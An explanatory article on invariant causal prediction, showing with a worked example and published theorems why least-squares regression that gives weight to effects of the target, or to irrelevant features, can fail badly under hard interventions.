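# Why least-squares predictors fail under hard interventions, and how invariant causal prediction removes the features responsible

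## Features, environments and interventions

Linear regression predicts one quantity, the target, from a weighted sum of other measured quantities, the features. A feature that does not cause the target can still receive a small weight, which does little or no harm as long as new data arise in the same way as the old. But if someone sets the feature from outside, it can take any value, and the prediction shifts by the weight times the change even though the change does not affect the target. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is a statistical method that compares data from different conditions to keep such features out of the predictor.

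The barometer is a standard example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*. When atmospheric pressure falls, the mercury drops and a storm arrives shortly afterwards, so the mercury level is a good predictor of storms. If someone lowers the mercury with a pump, no storm follows, but a forecaster who relies on the mercury level will still predict one.

### Weights and squared error

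A linear predictor has the form

Ŷ = w0 + w1X1 + … + wpXp,

where Y is the target, Ŷ the prediction, X1 to Xp the features and the w's the weights. The squared error on a single case is (Y − Ŷ)², so a miss of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a miss of 1. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest average squared error on the data at hand. If an analyst stacks data from several sources and fits one regression to the lot, that is pooled least squares.

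The least-squares weight on X1 measures an association. It is the amount by which the best linear prediction of Y rises when the observed X1 is one unit higher and the other features are the same. We calculate it the same way whether X1 causes Y, Y causes X1, or something else causes both. This is not a problem when predicting the next case from the same source, where a barometer reading can help forecast the weather without causing it.

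### Structural equations, hard and soft interventions

Working out what happens when someone sets a feature takes a model of how each variable comes about. A structural equation model has one equation per variable, with the variable on the left and whatever determines it on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill, with equations that include

Flame = Gas level × Igniter,
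Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on.

The variables on the right of an equation are the direct causes, or parents, of the variable on the left. A variable's descendants are the variables it influences, directly or through others, so the cooked meat is a descendant of the gas level. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If the model omits the flame, the gas level becomes a direct cause of the cooked meat. Equations for real data also include a noise term, which represents all unmeasured causes.

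An intervention replaces one equation in the model and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match. The flame no longer depends on the gas or the igniter, so "Flame = 1" replaces its old equation. This is a hard intervention, usually written do(Flame = 1). It changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level, because changing a variable affects only its descendants.

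A soft intervention changes how a variable arises without cutting it off from its causes. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines contrast a drug trial, which is a hard intervention, with a cash grant, which is a soft one. In the trial, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so a patient's age cannot influence the choice as it otherwise might. A grant that adds $10,000 a year to people's incomes leaves income still dependent on education and parental income. They point out that researchers often have to use soft interventions. Assigning whole incomes at random, for example, would be extremely expensive, and it would be unethical to leave some people with less than they need to live on. In biology, *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives gene knockout as an example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as an example of a soft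 one.

The difference between soft and hard interventions matters a lot for a predictor when the feature is an effect of the target. A hard intervention removes all the information the feature carries about the target, while a soft intervention usually leaves some, though perhaps less than before or of a different kind.

### Environments and the invariance assumption

An environment is a setting in which someone collects data, and distributions may differ between environments. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the examples of ten countries and successive blocks of time in an economic series. An environment can also be an experiment, even if nobody knows exactly which variables it directly affects. The analyst needs a label on each data point identifying its environment.

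Machine learning practitioners commonly discard that label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) recall in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that the original NIST images of handwriting came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of the MNIST version shuffled them so that the training and test data had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass, but it also destroys the evidence about which relations hold across writers.

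Using that evidence requires some assumption about what stays the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that in every environment

Y = μ + γ1X1 + … + γpXp + ε,

with the same intercept μ, the same weights γ and the same distribution of the noise ε. The noise must also be independent of the features that have non-zero weights. Everything else may change: the features can have any distribution whatever, and a different one in each environment. A set of features is an invariant set if the distribution of the target, given those features, is the same in every environment.

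Peters and colleagues deliberately state this assumption without mentioning causes. They prove separately that, in a linear structural equation model, the direct causes of Y satisfy it as long as no environment arises from an intervention on Y itself. Interventions on other variables, hard or soft, replace only those variables' equations, so the equation for Y keeps its weights and its noise, which is all the assumption requires. The proof also requires the noise in Y to be independent of the noise in the variables upstream of it, which rules out most hidden common causes.

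A set of features that omits a direct cause of Y may not be invariant. The influence of the missing cause ends up in the residual, the part of Y left over after prediction, so the residual varies more in environments where that cause varies more. Adding a feature appeared to remove an instability in data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied clearly more in the interventional data than in the observational data, so its distribution was not invariant on its own. Once Peters and colleagues conditioned on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. This does not establish invariance, because the test may have had too little data to detect a remaining difference.

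More than one set of features can be invariant. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, and every set passes if the data are jointly normal. ICP therefore needs data from several environments. To avoid choosing arbitrarily among the sets that pass, it tests every set for invariance and keeps only the features common to all the sets it accepts.

The demand for identical noise is the assumption most open to objection. A target might respond to its causes in the same way everywhere and still be noisier in one country than in another. Arjovsky and colleagues build an example of this kind and conclude that matching residual distributions is unsuited to it. For squared error, their own definition of invariance requires only that the average of Y given the chosen features be the same across environments. The stricter assumption is more restrictive, but it lets a test treat a change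 in the spread of the residuals, as well as a change in the weights, as evidence against a set of features. Researchers still build on this approach. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) starts from the linear framework of Peters and colleagues, and *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) keeps the search for invariance but criticizes methods based on tests as sometimes too conservative.

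### Haavelmo and autonomy

The underlying idea is about seventy years older than the method. In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo asked how to predict consumption if a government held national income at a chosen level. According to Pearl's *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014), he modified the equation that determined income and kept the others. In 1960 Strotz and Wold instead deleted the equation, and the do-operator developed from that deletion. Haavelmo also saw that the coefficient a in a structural equation y = ax + noise can differ from the slope of a regression of y on x. In modern terms, a is the rate at which the average of y changes as someone sets x to different values.

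In 1944 Haavelmo discussed the property that makes such predictions possible, which he called "autonomy", a term he took from a memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. A relation is autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. Haavelmo gave the example of a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road yield an accurate curve relating the position of the gas pedal to the top speed. The curve may be all a driver needs, but it can fail as soon as any working part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. A regression that relies on an effect of the target is like the pedal curve, because it is accurate while the system stays the same but can fail when part of it changes.

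According to Bühlmann, Haavelmo already understood that causal variables lead to invariance, but nobody considered inferring causes from invariance in data until Peters and colleagues did. Bühlmann is one of those colleagues, so his account of who had the idea first is not neutral. Still, he plausibly suggests that the idea came late because invariance is much easier to establish with today's large data sets.

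### The running example

A small model with one target and three features is enough to show the whole problem. Its equations are

Y = X1 + e,
Z = gY + h,

and the third feature, N, is independent of everything else. The noise terms e and h each have variance 1, they are independent of X1 and of each other, and all means are zero. In Environment 1, g = 1 and both X1 and N have variance 1. In Environment 2, g = −0.5 and both have variance 4. Half of the data come from each environment.

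X1 is the only direct cause of Y. Z is a descendant of Y and an unstable feature, meaning that its relation to Y changes across environments. N is an irrelevant feature, meaning that it adds nothing to prediction once X1 is known, and its ideal weight is zero. The phrase "spurious uncorrelated variables" comes from a figure caption in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020), for a reinforcement-learning experiment with three state variables. It could describe either Z or N, but the two get their weights for different reasons, so separate names are safer.

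The variances and covariances follow from the equations. For instance, the variance of Y is the variance of X1 plus 1, and the covariance of Y and Z is g times the variance of Y.

| Quantity | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of X1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Variance of N | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Variance of Y | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Variance of Z | 3 | 2.25 | 2.625 |
| Covariance of X1 and Y | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
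| Covariance of X1 and Z | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Covariance of Y and Z | 2 | −2.5 | −0.25 |
| Correlation of Y and Z | 0.82 | −0.75 | −0.08 |

The invariance assumption holds here by construction. Y minus X1 equals e, which has variance 1 in both environments, so X1 on its own is an invariant set. Z on its own is not invariant, because the slope from regressing Y on Z alone is 2/3 in Environment 1 and about −1.11 in Environment 2. These two relations nearly cancel in the pooled data, where the correlation between Z and Y is −0.08, so an analyst who screened features by their correlation with the target would probably disregard Z.

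Observing a value of Z is different from setting it. In Environment 1, the best linear prediction of Y when Z is observed to be 3 is 2. The intervention do(Z = 3) replaces the equation for Z but leaves Y equal to X1 + e, so Y still averages zero. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with the same chain, from cause to target to effect, and one of the environments they allow sets the effect to 10⁶. Across all the environments they allow, the only linear predictor with finite worst-case squared error has a weight of 1 on the cause and 0 on the effect.

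## How much error one weight causes when its feature is set by hand

When someone sets a feature to a value a, the mean squared error of a linear predictor is a quadratic function of a. How fast the error grows depends on how much the prediction and the target each change per unit change in a.

### The error formula

Suppose all the structural equations are linear and the intervention do(Xj = a) sets Xj to a. Every variable in the model then equals a part that does not depend on a, plus a constant times a. For Y, that constant is the total effect T of Xj on Y, which is the direct effect plus the effects that pass through other variables. For example, if each unit of X2 directly raises Y by 3 and raises X3 by 2, and each unit of X3 raises Y by 0.5, then the total effect of X2 on Y is T = 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.

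The prediction has a slope as well. A one-unit rise in Xj moves the prediction by wj, and it also moves any other features that depend on Xj, each of which shifts the prediction by its own weight. The sum is the predictor's total response R:

R = wj + the sum of wk × tkj over the other features,

where tkj is the total effect of Xj on Xk. In a large model it is easier to put all the direct effects in a matrix B. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, write the solution of the model as (I − B)⁻¹ times the noise and any outside shifts, so the entries of that inverse are the total effects.

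Subtracting the prediction from the target gives

Y − Ŷ = U + (T − R)a,

where U is the error under do(Xj = 0). If U averages zero, as it does in the running example, squaring and averaging gives

mean squared error = mean of U² + (R − T)²a².

If U has some other average, there is one more term, proportional to a, which the a² term eventually outgrows.

The error therefore stays bounded only if R equals T. When Xj does not affect Y, T is zero, and any non-zero R can make the error arbitrarily large. Even a response of 0.001 adds 100 to the squared error when a is 10,000. The formula does not include the correlation between Xj and Y in the training data, so a low correlation gives no protection. Rothenhäusler and colleagues state more generally that least squares "can have arbitrarily high predictive error" if the test data come from an intervention.

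### Setting Z in the running example

Pooled least squares on the running example gives the predictor 1.020X1 + 0.099Z, as the next section explains. Its mean squared error on the training data is 0.975, compared with 1 for X1 alone, so including Z looks like a small improvement.

Z influences no other variable, so R is just its weight, 0.099, and T is zero. With X1 at its pooled variance of 2.5, the error under do(Z = a) is

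1.001 + 0.0098a².

The noise in Y contributes 1 to the error, and the weight on X1 contributes another 0.001 because it is 1.020 instead of 1. Setting Z to 10 adds about 0.98, and setting it to 100 adds about 98. The predictor that uses only X1 has an error of 1 whatever the value of Z.

Whether this error matters depends on how often Z is set by hand. Suppose a share p of future cases have Z set to 10 and the rest arise as in training. The average error is then 0.975(1 − p) + 1.981p. When p is above about 2.5%, this exceeds 1, the average error without Z, and the analyst would have done better to leave Z out. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

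| Z set to | Error of the pooled fit | Share of cases that wipes out the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.001 | 96% |
| 3 | 1.089 | 22% |
| 10 | 1.981 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 99.03 | 0.025% |

The standard deviation of Z in the pooled data is about 1.6, so a value of 3 would not look unusual, but 10 is far outside the training data. If Z is set to 100, one case in about 4,000 is enough.

The training gain is also an average over two different environments. The pooled fit has an error of 0.836 in Environment 1 and 1.115 in Environment 2, where it is already worse than X1 alone. Someone whose future cases all resemble Environment 2 would therefore gain nothing by using the pooled fit.

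The weight on Z can cause error even without an intervention on Z. Under do(X1 = a), Y rises by a, and Z changes with it. In Environment 1, the predictor's total response is 1.020 + 0.099 = 1.119 per unit of X1, while the true total effect is 1. Setting X1 to 100 therefore adds about 141 to the squared error, more than setting Z to 100 does. In Environment 2, where Z moves in the opposite direction, the same intervention adds about 9. The predictor with a weight of 1 on X1 and 0 on Z has a squared error of 1 in both cases.

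Softer interventions can also increase the error. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that each measurement error that is independent of everything else increases the prediction error by the square of the feature's weight times the variance of the measurement error. If the readings of Z pick up noise with a variance of 100, the pooled fit's error goes up by 0.98, the same increase the formula gives for fixing Z at 10.

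### When responses cancel

A non-zero weight on a feature that does not affect the target is usually dangerous, but not always, because the formula contains the total response R rather than the weight wj, and the two can differ.

Suppose a firm wants to know the weight of the goods on a truck, and has the truck's empty weight and a weighbridge reading:

Loaded weight = Goods + Empty weight + scale error.

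The obvious predictor of a truck's load is its loaded weight minus its empty weight. The empty weight has a coefficient of −1, although we assume it has no effect on how much the firm loads. If someone swaps in a truck that is a tonne heavier, the loaded weight also rises by a tonne, so the total response is R = −1 + 1 = 0 and the prediction doesn't change. Dropping the empty weight because it does not cause the target would make the predictor worse. The empty weight's coefficient would then be zero, but the total response to it would be 1, so the prediction would rise by a tonne even though the load stayed the same.

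The cancellation works only for that intervention. If someone tampers with the scale and sets the loaded weight directly, the empty weight does not change to compensate, and the error is unbounded again. The cancellation must also be exact, which it is here because of how weights add up. If the two coefficients come from a regression, estimation error will usually leave a small remainder, and a large enough intervention will turn it into a large error.

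Bühlmann gives a general version for soft interventions that shift variables in particular directions. A predictor's residuals have the same distribution under all such shifts exactly when they are uncorrelated, in the training data, with the outside variables that produce the shifts. Each outside variable puts one linear condition on the weights. If there are fewer of these variables than features, many sets of weights may satisfy the conditions, so the causal weights may not be the only safe choice.

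### Setting every feature at will

Cancellation depends on one feature dragging another along. If someone can set all the features at once, to any values, that no longer happens, and the only effects left are the direct ones. Write γ1 to γp for the direct effects on Y, as in the invariance assumption. With the correct intercept, the error under do(X1 = x1, …, Xp = xp) is

the noise variance of Y + ((γ1 − w1)x1 + … + (γp − wp)xp)².

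If one weight differs from its causal coefficient, setting that feature to a large enough value and the rest to zero makes the mean squared error arbitrarily large. Only the causal coefficients keep the error bounded, and it then equals the noise variance. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, calls it well known that the causal function has the smallest worst-case error over all hard interventions of this kind. This holds even if X and Y have hidden common causes, because setting X from outside removes their effect on X, but they make the causal coefficients much harder to find.

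Interventions on one feature at a time are enough to determine all the weights, provided that every feature can be intervened on and the model has no feedback loops. The last feature in the causal order moves no other feature, so its total response is its own weight, which must equal its direct effect. The feature before it can move no other feature except the last, whose weight is already correct, so its own weight must be correct too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier feature in turn.

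In the truck example, neither feature causes the goods, so by this argument the only linear predictor with bounded error is a constant, the average load. A predictor is protected against someone setting the scale to an arbitrary number only if it ignores the scale.

### Two worst-case theorems

Two published theorems make this precise, under somewhat different assumptions. Theorem 1 of *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) starts from an invariant set and assumes the same linear model and noise conditions as Peters and colleagues. It also assumes that the invariance holds in the test environment.

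The predictor comes from regressing Y on the invariant set and giving every other feature a weight of zero. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that no other linear predictor has a smaller worst-case squared error over the test distributions that leave Y given the invariant set unchanged. (There is also a technical condition that the distributions have densities with respect to a common product measure. With ordinary densities, this excludes fixing a feature at exactly one value, but not drawing it from a very narrow range around that value.)

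For any test distribution in the class, the class also contains one that has the same joint distribution of Y and the invariant set but makes the other features independent of both. Under this new distribution, the other features carry no information about Y, so any rival predictor can at best match the regression on the invariant set. This proves the theorem without letting any quantity go to infinity. In the running example, shuffling the values of Z among the cases makes Z independent in this way, and the pooled fit's error becomes about 1.027.

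Theorem 1 applies to any invariant set, not only to the direct causes, and does not establish that the best predictor is unique, which limits what it protects against. Suppose g were 1 in both environments. X1 and Z together would then be an invariant set, and the best predictor from them would be 0.5X1 + 0.5Z, with an error of 0.5. The theorem would cover this predictor, but only for test distributions in which Y still has the same relation to X1 and Z. The intervention do(Z = 10) breaks that relation and raises the error above 26. Training data cannot rule out such a change. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call the assumption about the test environment strong and untestable, but they doubt that anything useful could be proved without an assumption of this type.

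The second result, Proposition 3.2 of *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021), gives conditions under which the causal function is the only linear predictor with the smallest worst-case error. Y is a linear function of the features plus noise, and the noise may share hidden causes with the features. Interventions can act on the features, or on outside variables that influence them, but do not change the equation for Y or the hidden causes. The key condition is that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of the features, E[XXᵀ], has no upper limit across the interventions.

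The eigenvalue condition in Proposition 3.2 means that the interventions can spread the features out without limit in every direction at once. One direction isn't enough. In the running example, if someone always set X1 to −5 times Z, the errors from the two wrong weights in the pooled fit would cancel, and its error would stay at 1 however large Z became. Setting the features to independent random values with larger and larger variances satisfies the condition. Interventions that only fix two or more features at constants do not, because they give a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is zero, so the direct argument above has to cover them.

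Christiansen and colleagues prove the proposition by contradiction. They show that if a rival does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case, the mean squared gap between the two predictions is at most four times the noise variance of Y. But if the rival has different weights, the gap is at least the smallest eigenvalue times the squared distance between the two sets of weights, and this lower bound can be arbitrarily large.

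The features here may include effects of the target, Y. Christiansen and colleagues show how to rewrite a model with the same chain as the running example (cause → Y → effect) so that their framework covers shifts in the effect.

Both theorems concern the worst case, but someone who expects ordinary variation might care more about the average error. For a chain like the one from X1 to Y to Z, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show that if each environment draws its own g at random with mean zero, the pooled fit's average error over new environments is never lower than that of the predictor based on X1. If the mean is not zero, this holds only if g varies enough, which seems right, since a fairly steady relation to Z is worth using.

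### What "unbounded" leaves open

The error is unbounded in the formula, but in practice a real feature has a limited range, which also limits the error. If Z could only take values from −5 to 5, the pooled fit's error under do(Z = a) could never exceed about 1.25. Software that rejects readings outside the training range would impose a similar cap, but it would not prevent the error caused by setting Z to 3.

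Rothenhäusler and colleagues remark that perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large in practice, and that protecting against all of them reduces accuracy on ordinary data. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, agree that the causal predictor is conservative when the changes are moderate. In the running example, ignoring Z raises the error only from 0.975 to 1, but if g were 1 everywhere, it would double the error from 0.5 to 1. Suppose a soft intervention adds a constant c to Z in this second version. The predictor 0.5X1 + 0.5Z then has an error of 0.5 + 0.25c², which is lower than the error of X1 alone as long as c is below about 1.4. A later section describes predictors designed for interventions of limited size.

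The guarantee also no longer holds if someone intervenes on the target. Adding a constant v to Y, other than through the features, adds v² to the causal predictor's error. If v and the features can all take any value, no linear predictor has a bounded error.

The condition that the feature is set "from outside" may also fail. A doctor who gives higher doses to sicker patients sets the dose, but the dose still depends on how sick the patient is. Christiansen and colleagues split the error under an intervention into three parts: the squared gap between the predictor and the causal function, the noise variance, and a term for any association between the noise and that gap. The third part vanishes if the features are set independently of the hidden causes. Otherwise it can be negative, and a predictor with non-causal weights may do better than the causal function in those cases. They prove that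 if at least one intervention in the set removes the features' dependence on hidden causes, the causal function is optimal in the worst case over the whole set, though other predictors may be equally good.

Calculating the error under do(Z = 100) requires almost no assumption that the true relationships are linear. The prediction is linear in Z because the analyst built it that way, and Z has no effect on Y at any value. The claim that the predictor X1 keeps its error of 1 under do(X1 = 100) is weaker, because it requires Y = X1 + e to still hold at X1 = 100, and the training data contain almost no values of X1 beyond about 6.

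Christiansen and colleagues show that when the causal function is known only to be continuous and interventions reach a region outside the training data, a predictor's worst-case error has no guaranteed limit. For any predictor and any amount, some model fits the training distribution perfectly but puts the predictor's worst-case error more than that amount above the best possible. Suppose instead that the causal function's slope never exceeds K, the interventions are independent of the hidden causes, and no intervention goes further than a distance δ from the training data. A predictor that matches the causal function on the training data and obeys the same slope limit then has a worst-case squared error at most 4δ²K² above the best possible. With K = 1, that excess could be as much as 4 when interventions reach one unit beyond the data and 400 when they reach ten units, even for a predictor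 that uses only the direct causes.

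## Why least squares gives weight to features it should ignore

In the running example, the pooled fit gives Z a weight of 0.099, although Z does not cause Y and its pooled correlation with Y is only −0.08. A feature can get such a weight because it is an effect of the target, because the sample is finite, or because the fitting method shrinks the weights. More data removes some of these weights but not others. A low correlation with the target does not reliably show that a feature will avoid such a weight, partly because "uncorrelated" has several meanings.

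### Three meanings of "uncorrelated"

N is independent of the target and of every other feature, so its least-squares weight is zero with unlimited data.

Least squares can give a feature a nonzero weight even when the feature is independent of the target. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two features, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is the quantity to be predicted and d is an unrelated disturbance. The weights 1 and −1 recover s exactly, so x2 gets as large a weight as x1 in magnitude, even though x2 carries no information about s on its own. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, and the truck's empty weight in the previous section was another. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes x1 as an effect of both the target and the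 suppressor, which makes the suppressor informative about the target once x1 is known.

The running example would contain a suppressor if someone measured part of h, the noise in Z. Suppose a feature D accounts for half the variance of h in Environment 1. The best linear prediction of Y is then X1/3 + 2Z/3 − 2D/3, which gives D a nonzero weight even though D is independent of Y.

"Should ignore" can also mean that a feature is irrelevant given the direct causes, even if it is highly correlated with the target. For example, let C be X1 plus noise of variance 1. In Environment 1, C has a correlation of 0.5 with Y, but with unlimited data, least squares gives C zero weight when X1 is also included. Similarly, in the reinforcement-learning experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each new value of x3 is the previous value of x2 plus noise, so x3 is correlated with x2 but doesn't help predict the next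 state once the current x2 is known.

Z is uncorrelated with Y in a third and much weaker sense, because their opposite correlations in the two environments nearly cancel when the data are pooled. The cancellation depends on how much of the data comes from each environment. If nine-tenths came from Environment 1, the pooled correlation would be 0.60.

### Effects of the target

Suppose an analyst knows X1 and wants to predict Y in a single environment. The only unknown part of Y is its noise, e. Z helps because it contains a trace of e: subtracting gX1 from Z leaves ge + h, which has variance g² + 1 and covariance g with e. The best linear prediction of e is therefore g/(g² + 1) times (Z − gX1), and adding this to X1 gives

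weight on X1 = 1/(g² + 1), weight on Z = g/(g² + 1).

The mean squared error is also 1/(g² + 1). For the pooled data, the weights follow from the condition that the residual has zero covariance with each feature. With the pooled variances and covariances from the first section, that condition is

2.5w1 − 0.5wZ = 2.5,
−0.5w1 + 2.625wZ = −0.25.

| Data | Weight on X1 | Weight on Z | Mean squared error |
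|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Environment 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Pooled | 1.020 | 0.099 | 0.975 |

Within each environment, using Z lowers the error from the 1 that X1 gives alone. The weight on the true cause falls below 1 because Z carries some of the same information. The pooled weights are not averages of the weights in the other two rows, and the pooled weight on X1 lies outside the range from 0.5 to 0.8.

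Z has a positive pooled weight even though its pooled covariance with Y is negative, because the weight depends on Z's covariance with e, the noise in Y, rather than with Y itself. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) writes the least-squares weights as the causal weights plus a correction, which is the inverse of E[XXᵀ] times the average products of the features with e. The covariance of Z with e is g in each environment, which averages to 0.25. The covariance of Z with Y is −0.25 because Y also contains X1, whose pooled covariance with Z is −0.5. Regressing Z on X1 leaves a variance of 2.525, so the weight on Z is 0.25/2.525, or 0.099.

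Changing g in Environment 2 shows that the pooled correlation of Z and Y can be zero when the weight on Z is not, and vice versa. At g = −0.4, the correlation is exactly zero, but the weight is 0.127. At g = −1, the correlation is −0.38, but the weight is exactly zero. An analyst who screens features by their correlation with the target can therefore miss a feature that receives weight or flag one that receives none.

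Rojas-Carulla and colleagues work out the pooled weight for any number of equally represented environments. In their model, Y is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian causes plus noise of variance σ², and Z = γY + η. Only γ differs between environments. Write m for the average of γ over the training environments, q for the average of γ², V for the variance of Y, S for the part of V that comes from the causes, and ση² for the variance of η. Then

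wZ = mσ²/(qV + ση² − m²S),

and the weight on each cause is its causal weight times 1 − m·wZ. (The published formula has V² where this one has V, but minimizing the loss they start from gives V.) The running example doesn't quite fit the model, because the variance of X1 also changes. If it were 2.5 in both environments, the weight on Z would be 0.082.

The formula explains their Proposition 2, the result from the previous section about environments that each draw their own γ with mean zero. If the variance of these draws is Σ², the pooled fit's average error exceeds σ² by

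wZ²(VΣ² + ση² + m²S),

which cannot be negative, whatever the value of wZ. One might expect a mean of zero to protect the analyst, but m is the average over the few environments in the training data. If the two draws happen to be 1 and −0.5, m is 0.25 and Z gets a weight. With the variance of X1 at 2.5 and Σ² = 1, the average excess is only about 0.03 on an error of 1. So the proposition shows that relying on Z costs something on average here, but not that it costs much.

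Rojas-Carulla and colleagues illustrate the proposition by simulating 10,000 cases, each with two training environments. They draw γ and the variances of the causes and of η at random, keep σ² the same, and calculate the expected errors from their formulas. The pooled fit has the higher error throughout. Both its error and the spread of that error grow with Σ². When Σ² is close to zero, the two methods coincide, because γ is then close to zero everywhere and Z carries almost no information about Y.

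A feature can be correlated with the noise in Y without being an effect of Y. *Endogeneity in high dimensions* (Fan and Liao, 2012) also lists omitted variables, measurement errors and biased selection of cases as causes. Measurement error can even give weight to a feature that would otherwise be irrelevant. Suppose the analyst in Environment 1 has only the noisy copy C and a reading of X1 with an error of variance 1. The two are equally informative about X1, so least squares gives each a weight of 1/3. Although C would be irrelevant if the true X1 were known, it is still relevant given the reading, and collecting more readings of the same quality doesn't change this.

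### Sampling noise

In any finite sample, N has some chance correlation with the noise in Y, which gives it a weight.

To find the typical size of the weight, regress N on X1 and call the remainder Ñ. When the analyst regresses Y on X1 and N together, the estimated weight on N is the sum of ÑᵢYᵢ over all cases divided by the sum of Ñᵢ². Since Ñ is uncorrelated with X1 in the sample, the X1 part of Y drops out, leaving the sum of Ñᵢeᵢ divided by the sum of Ñᵢ². This has an average of zero, and for n cases its variance is about

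σ²/(n × Var(N) × (1 − ρ²)),

where σ² is the variance of e and ρ is the correlation between N and X1.

In the running example, σ² is 1, the pooled variance of N is 2.5 and ρ is zero. With 1,000 cases, the variance of the weight on N is 1/2,500 = 0.0004, so a typical weight is √0.0004 = 0.02. The intervention do(N = 100) then adds an average of 0.0004 × 100² = 4 to a squared error that is otherwise about 1. The added error is below 2 in half of all samples and above 15 in about one in twenty.

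In general, do(N = a) adds σ²a²/(n × Var(N)) to the squared error on average, so the error doubles when N is set to about √n standard deviations. With 1,000 cases that is about 32 standard deviations, or N = 50, and with 100,000 cases it is N = 500. More data shrinks the error added by an intervention of any given size, but with any finite sample, a large enough intervention can still make the error arbitrarily large.

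An irrelevant feature that is correlated with a direct cause gets a larger weight. If the correlation between N and X1 were 0.9, the variance of the weight would be about five times as large. The typical weight would be 0.046, and do(N = 100) would add about 21 to the squared error.

*Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) warns that when analysts search through many features, some unrelated ones will have large correlations with the target by chance. With 100 cases and 1,000 independent irrelevant features, for example, the largest chance correlation is typically about 0.33, and a regression on the feature with that correlation would appear to explain about a ninth of the target's variance. The formula above doesn't cover a feature picked for its high correlation, because picking this way favours features with large chance weights. According to *Challenges of Big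 Data Analysis* (2013), many such features lead analysts to seriously underestimate the noise variance, and then to draw wrong conclusions about which features are significant.

### Shrinkage and early stopping

An irrelevant feature can get a weight even when the data contain no noise at all. Suppose y = x2 exactly, and a second feature x3 has a correlation of 0.9 with x2. Both have mean zero and variance 1. Ordinary least squares gives the right weights, 1 and 0, with zero error. Ridge regression instead minimizes

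average squared error + λ(w2² + w3²),

where the penalty λ keeps the weights small. With λ = 0.1, setting the derivatives to zero gives

1.1w2 + 0.9w3 = 1,
0.9w2 + 1.1w3 = 0.9,

and the solution is w2 = 0.725 and w3 = 0.225. Because x2 and x3 are so alike, moving some weight from one to the other hardly changes the predictions, and the average squared error is only 0.015. But it lowers the sum of squared weights from 1 to 0.58. If x3 affects nothing else, do(x3 = 100) adds 506 to the squared error.

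The correct weights (1, 0) are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), the directions of the features' sum and difference. The data have variance 1.9 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second. Ridge multiplies the component of the correct weights in each direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance along that direction. With λ = 0.1, this keeps 95% of the first component and 50% of the second. The weight on x2 is half the sum of these two fractions, and the weight on x3 is half their difference.

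Strengthening the penalty doesn't always shrink the weight on x3. In this example the weight rises to 0.31 when λ is about 0.44, then declines as the penalty pushes all the weights towards zero. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove related results for regressions with many features, some of them irrelevant but correlated with the causes. They measure reliance on the irrelevant features by replacing the causes with fresh, independent values and calculating the covariance of the prediction with the original target. This covariance is zero on average without a penalty, but generally not with one. They also show that, given enough data and causes that are uncorrelated with one another, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance still increases with the penalty. An analyst who tunes the penalty on ordinary held-out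 data can therefore end up relying on irrelevant features without any sign of a problem.

Some models have an implicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli study a model that passes the features through a very large number of fixed random nonlinear units and fits weights only to their outputs. Even with λ = 0, it behaves like linear ridge regression with a positive penalty, which is about 0.05 for tanh units, 800 features and 2,000 cases. They also trained small neural networks to classify coloured digits and pictures of boats and trucks, and found that the networks still relied significantly on colour and background with almost no explicit penalty.

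Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces squared error fastest. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, treat the steps as infinitely small and measure training time t as the number of steps times their size. At time t, the weights have moved a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the way to the least-squares solution along a direction with variance s. In the example, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 give t = 10. The weights have then moved practically all the way along the sum direction but only 63% of the way along the difference direction, which leaves weights of 0.816 on x2 and 0.184 on x3. By t = 50, the weight on x3 has fallen to 0.003.

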